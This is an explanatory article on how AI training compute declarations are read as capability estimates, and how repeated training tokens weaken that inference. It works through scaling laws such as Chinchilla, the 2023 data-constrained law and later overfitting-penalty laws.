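# Unique and repeated training tokens in AI compute declarations

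## How a compute figure is turned into a capability estimate

A training compute declaration is a developer's or a state's statement, to a regulator or a treaty partner, of how many arithmetic operations were used to train an AI model. The operations are counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A post by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, and policy writers from Google DeepMind gives three practical reasons why regulators like the figure. Developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training starts, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the figure can be compared across organisations.

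Most readers of a declaration want to know what the model can do, and they infer this from the compute figure in three steps. They use the number of operations to estimate the model's size and the amount of training text, use those to estimate its prediction error, and use the prediction error to estimate its likely performance on tasks.

### What the figure counts

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers split the training text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The parameters (N) are the model's adjustable weights. During training, a forward pass produces the prediction, and a backward pass calculates how to change each weight slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable.

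The standard estimate of what this costs comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. In the forward pass each weight enters about one multiplication and one addition, which makes roughly 2N operations per token. The backward pass costs about twice as much, another 4N. For a run that processes D tokens in total, the compute C comes to

C ≈ 6ND

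The product 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, is a good approximation of training compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) counts the operations item by item for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and gets totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its weights, so N must be the number of active weights, as it is in *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to filling in its model database.

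In this formula, D is the total number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. Unique tokens (U) are the distinct tokens in the training corpus, each counted once. An epoch is one full pass over the corpus, so a run of R epochs has D = R × U. Notation varies between papers. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) uses R with a subscript for the number of extra epochs, which is R − 1 in the notation used here, so it is easy to be off by one epoch when comparing sources.

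Training a toy model with 1,000 parameters for one pass over 10,000 unique tokens takes 6 × 1,000 × 10,000 = 60 million FLOP. Four passes over 2,500 unique tokens take 6 × 1,000 × 2,500 × 4, which is also 60 million. Epoch AI's version of the formula includes the number of passes as a separate factor: 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs. Counting every pass in full is correct as accounting, because the chips do the same work on a token whether or not they have processed it before.

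Estimating compute from hardware does not help, because the calculation does not include the amount of training data. For ImageGPT, a 2020 image model, Epoch AI multiplied 2,500 chip-days by the number of seconds in a day, the chip's peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, and got 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. An auditor could confirm a declaration precisely from chip records and still not know whether the developer had 20 trillion unique tokens or 5 trillion.

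### From operations to predicted loss

Researchers track a language model's quality during development by its held-out loss, which is its prediction error on text that the developer kept out of training. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, then average over the text. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of one quarter gives 1.39. The unit is the nat, and lower is better.

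Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models of 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even with an ideal predictor, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by a model too small to represent the patterns in language, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. These two terms shrink as N and D grow, respectively, at rates set by the exponents α and β. With β at 0.3658, doubling the training tokens cuts the third term by about 22%.

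That value of β is a correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart in the 2022 paper and found that the published constants fitted them badly, for two reasons. The original fitting routine had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed, and the 2022 paper printed β as 0.28 where its source file had 0.2849, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The table gives both sets of constants and the loss each implies (own arithmetic) for a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens.

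| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Implied loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 1.79 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 1.88 |

Neither number is very reliable as an absolute forecast, because the example has about 60 times the parameters and 40 times the tokens of the largest models in the fit. Comparing two runs under the same constants is safer because E, which accounts for most of the disagreement, cancels out. However, the data term still differs between the fits by more than a factor of two.

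To use the law, a reader needs both N and D, but a FLOP figure alone gives only their product. The split between them affects capability. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, for about the same FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, although Chinchilla did worse in four of them. A reader who has only C usually assumes that the developer chose the split that minimises loss. By one of the 2022 paper's methods, the optimal training set for a model of 1 trillion parameters is 21.2 trillion tokens, which takes 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, so a declaration of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP suggests a training run close to the example in the table.

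The estimate assumes that every token is new to the model, although the formula does not show this. Hoffmann and colleagues are open about the assumption. Their runs covered less than one epoch of their corpus, they derived the third term for a single pass over the D tokens, and they left training for several epochs to future work. They also used training loss in place of held-out loss. This is valid only while each token is new, because the model's error on the next batch of training text is then its error on text it has never processed. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) identify this one-pass assumption as the main limit on the law's use when text is scarce. The assumption did not hold strictly even for Chinchilla, whose training run passed over its Wikipedia text 3.4 times and its main web collection 1.24 times.

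### From loss to tasks

The last step turns a loss into an expected score. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) does this with an S-shaped curve fitted to MMLU scores. A small difference in loss changes the score a lot where the curve is steep and hardly at all where it is flat. For tasks with several steps, the paper raises the score on one step to the power of the number of steps, which magnifies small gaps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes ten steps in a row about 11% of the time, compared with under 6% for a model that gets each step right 75% of the time.

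Such a curve describes an average, and individual tasks deviate from it. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) tracks individual questions across twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and five families of models. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when the correct answer was compared with only the other listed options, and scoring answers as simply right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. If more training raises the probability of the correct option from 2% to 4% and that of a tempting wrong one from 1% to 5%, the loss on that question improves, but the model's answer changes from right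 to wrong.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that a given task usually has no predictable scaling law, even when the training and validation text stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), by contrast, compares models of several sizes, trained with several methods of stretching a limited corpus, and finds that their task results fall on a single curve when plotted against validation loss. But its accuracy figure is a mean over five benchmarks. For harder tests such as mathematics and coding problems, where small models score near chance, it measures how well the model predicted the reference answer, which is itself a kind of loss. The two sets of findings are compatible because loss is a fair guide to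 average performance over a set of tests but a poor guide to any one skill, including those that worry regulators, such as carrying out cyberattacks.

Lourie and colleagues also rely on a 2025 result that models with equal loss have equal capabilities as long as their pretraining data are the same. A developer who trains four times on 5 trillion tokens may not meet this condition, because it may have carefully selected those tokens from a much larger corpus. The comparison is valid only if the smaller corpus is a representative sample of the larger one.

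The chain also describes only pretraining, the stage in which a model processes a large corpus. According to the post by Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers, pretraining took 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but its share has been shrinking since. In their example, OpenAI's o1-high scored 77% on a test of hard science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and they guess that the extra training took less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's. Such later training makes a FLOP figure understate capability. Repeated tokens make it overstate capability, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

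### Two runs, one declaration

Two hypothetical runs each train a model with 1 trillion parameters. Run A makes one pass over 20 trillion unique tokens, and run B makes four passes over 5 trillion. Both process 20 trillion tokens in total, so both developers truthfully declare 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Putting the parameter count N and total tokens D into the one-pass law gives the same loss for both runs, 1.88 with the refitted constants, and the same expected scores.

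If a repeated token were worth as much as a fresh one, that would be right. If it were worth nothing, B would be no better than a model trained on a single pass over 5 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and its declaration would overstate the useful compute fourfold. Experiments are needed to determine where B falls between these two cases, and Muennighoff's group proposed a law for this in 2023.

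How much the error matters to a regulator depends on how they use the compute figure. The Epoch AI post suggests that compute figures could help pick out models that deserve scrutiny, without predicting how capable they are. Overreading B then means that a model weaker than expected gets an unnecessary evaluation, which is a modest waste. The error matters more if officials set a threshold based on what past models could do at a given FLOP count. If those models were trained on repeated text, the threshold will be too high for a developer with plenty of fresh text, whose model reaches the same capability with fewer operations and stays below the threshold.

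Misreading a declaration matters more between treaty partners. A government that mistakes its rival's model B for one like A sees a lead that doesn't exist and has a reason to speed up its own programme. Under a common cap on FLOP, the party with more training text gets a better model from the same compute, and neither declaration shows this. Testing the model can add to the confusion. Epoch AI estimates undisclosed compute by fitting benchmark scores against known compute, then using that fit to infer a model's compute from its scores. If B is the weaker model, this method would tend to estimate its compute at less than the declared 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. An inspector might then suspect the developer of overstating its compute or holding the model back during the tests, when the cause was three extra passes over the same text.

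## The 2023 law for the value of repeated tokens

Until 2023 most developers of large language models made a single pass over their training text, so there was little evidence on the value of further passes. One exception was Galactica, a 2022 model for scientific text, trained for 4.25 epochs on 106 billion unique tokens. Its held-out loss fell for almost the whole run. But the developers had no comparison model trained on the same total number of tokens without repeats, so nobody could tell how much lower the loss would have been with only new text.

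Muennighoff and colleagues ran that comparison at several sizes. They released their study in May 2023 and published a revised version in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025. The study is the source of the common rule that four epochs are almost as good as fresh text. It also introduced the standard formula for effective data, the number of fresh tokens that would give the same loss as a run with repeats.

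### The experiments

The team trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion total tokens and for up to 1,500 epochs. The models used the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and most of them learned from subsets of C4, a filtered collection of English web text. Smaller corpora were always subsets of larger ones, which made it less likely that one run had better documents than another. The team always repeated the whole corpus and reshuffled it after every epoch.

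They also let runs continue after the held-out loss had started to rise, to see how far overfitting would go. A model overfits when it learns the particular texts in its corpus at the expense of predicting new ones. The models trained for the most epochs had the best training loss and the worst held-out loss, so the team compared the C4 models by their final loss on the same 210 million held-out tokens rather than their training loss.

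One set of experiments fixed the unique text at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens and varied the model size and the number of epochs, to find how a developer who has run out of new text can best use extra compute.

Another set of experiments fixed the compute for each model and varied the amount of unique text. It used three pairings of model size and total tokens: 2.8 billion parameters with 55 billion tokens, 4.2 billion with 84 billion, and 8.7 billion with 178 billion. Each pairing had eight versions, trained for 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 14 and 44 epochs. The largest model's training text had 178 billion unique tokens in the one-epoch version and only 4 billion in the 44-epoch version. A developer would truthfully declare about 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP for any of that model's eight runs, so these experiments come closest to the problem facing a reader of a declaration.

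### Deriving the formula

The law starts from one assumption: each time a model repeats a token, that token is worth a fixed fraction less than it was the time before. Call the fraction lost δ. The first pass over U unique tokens is worth U, the second is worth (1 − δ)U, the third (1 − δ)²U, and so on. After R epochs the effective data D' is the sum of all the passes:

D' = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^(R−1)U

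This is a geometric series, and the standard formula for its sum gives

D' = U[1 + ((1 − δ)/δ) × (1 − (1 − δ)^(R−1))]

Muennighoff's team then replaced δ with a constant that is easier to interpret, k = (1 − δ)/δ, which their paper writes as R_D*. If δ is small, k is close to 1/δ, and 1 − δ is close to e^(−δ), or e^(−1/k). Substituting these gives the law:

D' = U[1 + k(1 − e^(−(R−1)/k))]

With one epoch the exponential equals 1, the second term is zero, and D' is just U. With a few extra epochs, far fewer than k, D' is close to R × U, so repeats count almost in full. With very many epochs the exponential goes to zero and D' approaches but never exceeds U(1 + k). The final formula closely approximates the exact series. In Muennighoff and colleagues' worked example, with δ at 0.25 and five epochs, the exact series gives 3.05 times U and the final formula gives 3.21. This difference shrinks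 to 1.8% in the loss calculation, because the law raises effective data to a power of about 0.35.

To predict loss, D' takes the place of D in the one-pass law, but the number of parameters needs a correction as well. In the one-pass law, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by the same amount whether the corpus has a billion tokens or a single token, which can't be right. The team therefore worked out how many parameters would be optimal for one pass over the unique text, which is about one for every 20 tokens. They call this U_N, and parameters beyond it lose value in the same way that repeated tokens do:

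N' = U_N[1 + k_N(1 − e^(−(N/U_N − 1)/k_N))]

Here k_N is a second decay constant, which applies to parameters. When a developer repeats a small corpus to train a large model, both corrections apply, so the repeated tokens and many of the parameters count for less.

The team took the other constants from a separate fit to one-pass results on C4, then chose k = 15.4 and k_N = 5.3 to match 182 of their own runs. A k of 15.4 means that δ is about 6%. The paper's main text mistakenly gives the fraction of value a token loses per repetition as roughly 1 − 1/k, which would be 94%. The derivation in the appendix shows that the token keeps about 94% of its value and loses about 6%.

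### How much each epoch adds

With k rounded to 15, the ceiling is 16 times the unique tokens. Repeating 1 trillion tokens, however many times, will never give a better loss than one pass over 16 trillion fresh tokens. The table applies the formula to several epoch counts. The last column is the token value η, the average value of a repeated token when a fresh token is worth 1.

| Epochs (R) | Effective data, as a multiple of U | Effective data as a share of total tokens (D'/D) | Average value of a repeated token (η) |
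|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% | – |
| 2 | 1.97 | 98% | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.72 | 93% | 0.91 |
| 8 | 6.59 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 16 | 10.48 | 66% | 0.63 |
| 32 | 14.10 | 44% | 0.42 |
| 64 | 15.78 | 25% | 0.23 |

Four epochs include three repeats, so the exponent is −3/15, or −0.2, and e^(−0.2) is 0.819. Subtracting that from 1 leaves 0.181, multiplying by 15 gives 2.72, and adding 1 for the first pass gives 3.72 times U. The run processed 4 times U, so its tokens were worth 3.72/4, or 93%, as much as fresh ones. Run B in the previous section, which made four passes over 5 trillion tokens, therefore has about 18.6 trillion tokens of effective data, compared with 20 trillion for run A.

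The discount starts small and then grows quickly. Going from 32 to 64 epochs doubles the FLOP a developer would declare but adds only 12% to the effective data. Muennighoff and colleagues call k a rough "half-life", which is a loose description because after 15 extra epochs a repeated token has been worth 63% of a fresh one on average, and about 38% in the most recent pass.

These percentages are less certain than they look, because the team reports several versions of the law and k differs between them. The published version explains 78% of the variation in loss across the 182 runs, while the one-pass law, which counts every token as fresh, explains 14%. Discounting only the tokens, and not the parameters, lowers the fit to 74% and k to 2.9. Four epochs would then be worth 72% of fresh data instead of 93%, and the ceiling would be about 4 times U. Using the exact geometric series for both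 tokens and parameters raises the fit to 81% and lowers δ from 6% to about 1%. Four epochs would then be worth 98%, and 64 epochs would be worth 73% instead of 25%.

This spread probably arises because many of the runs that repeated a small corpus also had more parameters than the corpus could support, so the fit can attribute a poor loss to either discount. A k of 15 therefore only makes sense together with a k_N of 5.3. Using the 93% from the table without the parameter correction applies only one of the law's two discounts.

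### The evidence for four epochs

The best-known result is for the largest model, which has 8.7 billion parameters. Training it for four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens gave a validation loss only 0.5% higher than training it for one epoch on 178 billion.

The law roughly reproduces this. With the published constants, it puts the four-epoch loss about 0.7% above the one-epoch loss (own arithmetic). Repeated tokens contribute 0.2 points of that, and the parameter correction contributes the other 0.5, because 8.7 billion parameters is nearly four times the law's optimum for 44 billion tokens. The version that discounts only tokens gives 0.9%, and the exact series gives 1.6%. The published version therefore comes closest on this pair of runs, although the exact series fits the whole set slightly better.

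Reducing effective data by 7% has such a small effect because most of the model's loss doesn't depend on data. In the fit to C4, this model's predicted loss after one pass is about 2.19. Of that, 1.87 would remain with unlimited text and parameters, and only 0.16 comes from the limited number of tokens. A 7% cut in effective data raises that 0.16 by about 2.5%.

The team also checked whether repetition hurt performance on tasks by testing the models on 19 sets of questions and writing exercises, such as school science questions and summarising news articles. They gave each model zero to five worked examples before each question, and rescaled the scores so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect result gets 100. The average scores on C4 were as follows, with each row comparing runs that used the same total compute.

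| Model | 1 epoch | 4 epochs | 7 epochs | 14 epochs | 44 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion parameters | 20.9 | 20.6 | 19.7 | 19.2 | 14.1 |
| 4.2 billion parameters | 22.1 | 22.8 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 15.2 |
| 8.7 billion parameters | 26.2 | 26.8 | 23.5 | 22.4 | 18.3 |

There is no clear drop in scores by four epochs, a modest one by 14 and a large one by 44. The two smaller models' scores are averages over five training runs with different random seeds, and their standard errors are mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. The results table for the largest model gives no standard errors, and that model's scores fluctuate more. It scored 24.3 at three epochs, lower than at four or five, mostly because it did far worse than random guessing on one test with only 56 questions.

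The same experiment on OSCAR, a noisier web corpus, gave a similar pattern with slightly less favorable results. The smallest model's score fell from 19.4 at one epoch to 18.2 at four, a gap of about two standard errors. The tests are also fairly basic compared with the capabilities that worry regulators, and Muennighoff and colleagues say that their evaluation is far from comprehensive. It supports the claim that four epochs do little harm to average performance on simple language tasks, but it doesn't cover mathematics or programming.

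The four-epoch rule is therefore a judgement about how much lost value is small enough to ignore. The formula has no threshold at the fourth epoch, with three epochs worth 96% of fresh data and five worth 90%. Four epochs isn't a maximum either, as the team estimated that repetition gives meaningful gains up to about 16. With 100 million unique tokens, they got the lowest loss at 59 epochs, from a model with about 20 times as many parameters as the one-pass law recommends for that much text. That model used compute very inefficiently, but it was the best one available to a developer with plenty of chips and little text.

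In the formula, the 40th pass is still worth about 8% of a fresh one, so one of the paper's charts exaggerates slightly when it labels repetition "worthless" at 40 epochs. By then, though, a run has reached 93% of its ceiling.

The law also changes the best way to split compute between parameters and tokens. Because k_N is smaller than k, excess parameters lose value faster than repeated tokens, so a developer who is short of text should train a smaller model for more epochs. In a test with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP, a model with 6.3 billion parameters trained for 9.7 epochs reached a loss of 2.359, while one with 8.7 billion parameters trained for 7.1 epochs reached 2.376. The smaller model's average task score was also higher, at 25.9 against 23.5, but most of that gap comes from two small tests, so the loss is the better evidence. If a developer followed this advice,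 a reader who assumed the usual one-pass split from the FLOP figure alone would guess too many parameters and too few tokens.

### Runs where more epochs raised the loss

In the formula, each extra epoch adds at least a little effective data, so predicted loss can fall or level off as epochs increase but can never rise. In some of the team's own runs, loss did rise. The 44-epoch models in the fixed-compute experiments got worse partway through training, and the formula considerably underestimates their final loss. In very long runs with 100 million unique tokens, the models had a higher loss at 200 epochs and then improved again with more training, a pattern researchers call double descent.

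The team removed most such runs before fitting the constants, because the formula cannot represent them. This makes k somewhat optimistic, since it mostly describes runs that repetition did not badly harm.

Muennighoff and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that a developer can stop training when the loss levels off, so there is little use in predicting how much it would rise afterwards. They also expect that better regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage a model from memorising its corpus, would turn the rise into a plateau. This is still a conjecture, as they did not test the techniques they had in mind, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They tried a different method for choosing training settings such as the learning rate, and on 100 million tokens it gave a higher loss than their default settings.

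They also tried a version of the law in which too many epochs or parameters could raise the loss. It gradually reduced the exponents α and β towards zero instead of discounting the tokens. They fitted it to 296 runs, including ones where the loss had risen. But in the fitted version, extra passes lost value much too slowly, and the loss began to rise at a far higher epoch count than in the actual runs. They had no theoretical reason to prefer this version, and went back to the one in which the loss levels off.

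Their defence works better for a developer, who can watch the held-out loss and stop in time, than for the reader of a declaration, who sees only the finished total. If the loss stopped improving after 10 epochs but the developer trained for 30, the formula counts 20 epochs of gains that never happened. Even a developer who stops at the best point may stop well short of the ceiling of 16 times U.

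The constants also come from a narrow range of conditions. The team kept most training settings fixed, and they expect that a higher learning rate, for example, would make extra epochs lose value sooner. Their largest models had about 9 billion parameters, while the model in run B has 1 trillion, so applying the law to run B means extrapolating by a factor of more than 100. They also repeated every part of the corpus equally, so the law does not cover runs that repeat some texts far more often than others, as happens when a corpus contains duplicates.

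Later researchers had problems because the formula does not allow for a rise in loss. *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (2026), a study of models that classify sprays of particles in physics experiments, could not fit the formula well because the loss sometimes rose after only a few passes over the data. For language models, Lovelace and colleagues found that the 2023 approach predicts too low a loss after many passes, and that the error grows as the model gets larger relative to its unique data.

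## Why the tolerable number of epochs depends on model size and data

The 2023 law discounts four epochs by the same 7% whether the corpus holds a billion tokens or 10 trillion, and only its separate correction for surplus parameters links model size to data. Several groups tested this in 2025 and 2026 and found that the same number of epochs can have almost no effect on one run and seriously harm another, depending on the model's parameter count and the amount of unique text. They disagree about the direction of this dependence. Much of the disagreement is explained by differences in what each group held fixed, but some remains.

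### A penalty that grows with model size

Lovelace and colleagues began with the rising losses that the 2023 law cannot represent. They fitted the one-pass law to 60 single-epoch runs, then used it to predict the loss of their repeated runs as if every token were fresh. The gap between the prediction and the actual loss is the cost of repetition. It grew with the number of extra epochs, and it grew faster when the model was larger or the corpus smaller. Their simplest law adds this cost to the one-pass law as a fourth term:

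L = E + A/N^α + B/(R × U)^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U

The third term counts every repeated token in full. The fourth is an overfitting penalty, and P is a constant fitted to the runs. The benefit and harm of repetition are therefore separate terms, and after enough epochs the harm is larger.

The formula therefore implies a best number of epochs for each model and corpus. Setting the derivative with respect to R to zero gives (own arithmetic):

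R_best = [β × B × U^(1−β) / (P × N)]^(1/(1+β))

With the fitted β of 0.43, doubling the parameters cuts the best epoch count by 38%, and doubling the unique tokens raises it by about a third.

The law was fitted to runs with models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of filtered web text, and up to 16 epochs. None of these models above 500 million parameters made more than one pass over its data. On the runs that repeated data, the law explains 95% of the variation in loss, while the 2023 law explains 58% even after refitting. On the 2023 team's published runs, the figures are 94% and 87%.

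The single-constant form is still rough. For a model of 250 million parameters trained for eight epochs on 200 million tokens, it gives a penalty of about 0.20 nats (own arithmetic). A version with four fitted constants, in which each extra epoch adds more to the penalty than the last, gives 0.135.

Lovelace and colleagues also tested whether the laws are useful for choosing new runs, since a good fit to past runs doesn't show this. They fixed the number of unique tokens and the compute, used each of three laws to calculate the best model size and epoch count, and trained the three resulting models. The table gives the results for 500 million unique tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats, and the last column is the average loss on 19 language tasks. Lower is better for both.

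| Compute (FLOP) | Law used to choose the run | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity | Task loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^19 | One-pass law | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 | 1.35 |
| 1 × 10^19 | 2023 law | 550 million | 6 | 18.65 | 1.36 |
| 1 × 10^19 | Penalty law, four constants | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 | 1.30 |
| 2 × 10^19 | One-pass law | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 | 1.38 |
| 2 × 10^19 | 2023 law | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 | 1.40 |
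| 2 × 10^19 | Penalty law, four constants | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 | 1.34 |

The penalty law correctly predicted the best run at both compute levels and in a third setting with 250 million unique tokens. Each configuration appears to have been run only once, so the small gaps at 1 × 10^19 FLOP are weak evidence, but the gaps at 2 × 10^19 FLOP are large.

The two runs with 700 million parameters matter most for interpreting a declaration. They used the same corpus, but one trained for twice as many epochs and so used twice the FLOP. Its loss was about 0.1 nats higher. The derivative formula gives a best count of about six epochs for that model and corpus, which is between the two runs' epoch counts.

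The penalty law also reverses some of the 2023 advice, which was to train smaller models for more epochs when text is scarce. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the difference to the single-epoch constants that the 2023 team took from another laboratory's runs. Those constants explain only 71% of the variation among the 2023 team's own single-epoch runs, while refitted constants explain 99%. With the refitted constants, k_N rises from 5.3 to about 3,300, so the parameter correction has almost no effect, and the 2023 law then also favours larger models and fewer epochs.

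This means that the parameter correction in the 2023 law was largely making up for a poor baseline. The 2023 team's one direct comparison, in which the smaller of two models did better by training for more epochs, still holds. The penalty law, with its constants for those runs, also predicts that the smaller model does better, by 0.004 nats against a measured 0.017 (own arithmetic).

Training settings can change the penalty as much as model size does. Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, discourages memorisation. When Lovelace and colleagues raised it from 0.1, a standard value, to 1.0, the fitted P fell from 0.023 to 0.007. Strong weight decay made single-epoch runs worse, but with 250 million unique tokens it gave better results above roughly 3 × 10^18 FLOP. At 10^19 FLOP, the best run under standard weight decay was a model of 3 billion parameters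 trained for two epochs, with a perplexity of 23.1. Under strong weight decay it was a model of 1 billion parameters trained for six epochs, with a perplexity of 20.3. Stronger weight decay therefore tripled the best number of epochs at that compute, though compute figures don't reflect this setting.

P also differs between laboratories. Refitting it to the 2023 team's runs gives 0.003, an eighth of its value on the newer runs. The two sets of runs differ in architecture, tokenizer, corpus and range of epochs, so it is hard to say which of these caused the change in P.

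### Measuring a repeat against two baselines

The penalty law is a fitted curve that estimates the loss from repetition. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this loss by training comparison runs. For each run that repeated data, they trained two models of the same size for one epoch, one on the same unique tokens and the other on as many fresh tokens as the repeated run processed in total. The first comparison shows how much the extra epochs helped. The second shows how much the developer lost by not having more text, and it is the one that matters for a declaration because both runs have the same FLOP.

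They convert the gain into the token value η. If U_eq is the number of fresh tokens that would give the same loss as the repeated run, then

η = (U_eq − U)/(D − U)

For example, a model of 59 million parameters made two passes over 25 billion tokens. It reached the same loss as a single pass over about 46.2 billion fresh tokens would have given. The second pass therefore added the equivalent of about 21.2 billion fresh tokens, and η was 0.85.

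The main experiment covers five models of 23 million to 361 million parameters, trained on web text for 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 epochs. Total tokens per parameter, D/N, ranged from 5 to 300. The loss is in bits per byte of text, and 0.01 bits per byte is roughly 0.03 nats per token if a token covers about four bytes. Across all sizes and budgets, the excess loss over the run on fresh tokens follows one variable:

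z = (R − 1) × N_total/U

excess loss ≈ 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte

N_total counts all the weights, including the embeddings (the table that converts each token into a list of numbers). The variable z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter, the same quantity that Lovelace and colleagues use in their penalty. The two groups thus arrived at nearly the same form using different corpora, optimisers and methods. The fit explains 96% of the variation, but it excludes 27 of the 140 repeated runs because their excess loss was too small to separate from noise.

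A model trained for four epochs with 20 total tokens per parameter has 5 unique tokens per parameter, so z is 3/5, or 0.6, ignoring embeddings. The excess loss is then about 0.012 bits per byte, around 1% of these models' loss. That agrees with the 2023 finding that four epochs do little harm to the loss.

The picture for token value is less favourable. The second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one at every budget, but later epochs lost value quickly. Chai and Xiong define the critical epoch count, R_c, as the number of epochs at which η falls to one half:

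R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

The half-value point is four or five epochs for budgets of up to 20 tokens per parameter and 10 to 12 epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. It hardly depends on model size. Under the published 2023 law, it is about 25 epochs for every run (own arithmetic).

D includes the repeats, so a reader who knows only unique tokens per parameter can't use the formula directly. Substituting R × U for D and solving gives R_c ≈ 3.7 × (U/N)^0.32 (own arithmetic). Run B from the earlier example, with 1 trillion parameters and 5 trillion unique tokens, would reach the half-value point at about six epochs. Its four epochs are therefore within the limit if the formula holds at that scale.

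The critical number of epochs rises with the budget because repeats do better relative to fresh tokens when there is more data per parameter. The penalty for repetition falls almost in inverse proportion to unique tokens per parameter, while the gain from fresh text, which the repeats have to match, falls much more slowly as the budget grows.

A run can have both a low η and a small excess loss. If repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones over five epochs, the run has effective data of 3U where a fresh run would have 5U. This large reduction in effective data raises the prediction error only slightly, as in the 2023 runs. Excess loss is the more relevant measure of how capable the model is, while η is more relevant to how much of the compute did useful work.

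### Why studies disagree about model size

Some studies report that larger models tolerate fewer epochs, and others that they tolerate as many or more. Chai and Xiong ran three further experiments on the same kind of model, holding a different factor fixed in each, and found three different trends.

In one experiment, eight models were trained on the same billion unique tokens, with a separate complete run for each epoch count. The larger models did much worse with repetition. The three smallest, with up to 59 million parameters, showed no clear rise in loss even at 64 epochs. The table shows the other five.

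| Parameters | Unique tokens per parameter | Epochs at the lowest loss | Loss after 32 epochs, compared with one epoch (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 million | 7.9 | 15.3 | −0.087 |
| 252 million | 4.0 | 7.9 | −0.056 |
| 511 million | 2.0 | 5.8 | −0.009 |
| 1 billion | 1.0 | 4.1 | +0.191 |
| 2 billion | 0.5 | 3.6 | +0.496 |

The smallest model in the table still had a lower loss after 32 epochs than after one. The largest had a far lower loss after four epochs than after 32. Its loss after 32 epochs was about half a bit per byte above its one-epoch loss of about 1.05. The variable z accounts for the direction of this trend because, with U fixed, it rises in proportion to the number of parameters.

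According to Chai and Xiong, the same explanation applies to *To Repeat or Not to Repeat*, an influential 2023 study by Xue and colleagues, which found that degradation over several epochs gets worse as models grow. The study used T5 models, an earlier Google design, and the same amount of unique text for every model size.

When Chai and Xiong gave each model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, so that the corpus grew with the model, the trend almost vanished. For seven models of 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, the lowest loss on web text came at 3.7 to 4.4 epochs. On computer code it came earlier, at 3.1 epochs for the smallest model and about 2.5 for the largest. Twelve epochs on web text still gave a lower loss than one epoch at every model size, but on code the loss was 0.16 to 0.25 bits per byte higher than after one epoch. Chai and Xiong connect this with the lower entropy of code,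 which is more predictable than prose.

The flat trend on web text may not continue at larger sizes. Embeddings make up more than half of the weights in the smallest of these models but only about 7% in the largest, so z at a given epoch count fell by almost half as the models grew. Without that change, the z law and the one-pass fit together imply that the best epoch count falls by about 30% for each tenfold increase in model size (own arithmetic). Embeddings are already a negligible share of the weights at frontier scale, so larger models may need somewhat more unique text per parameter to tolerate four epochs.

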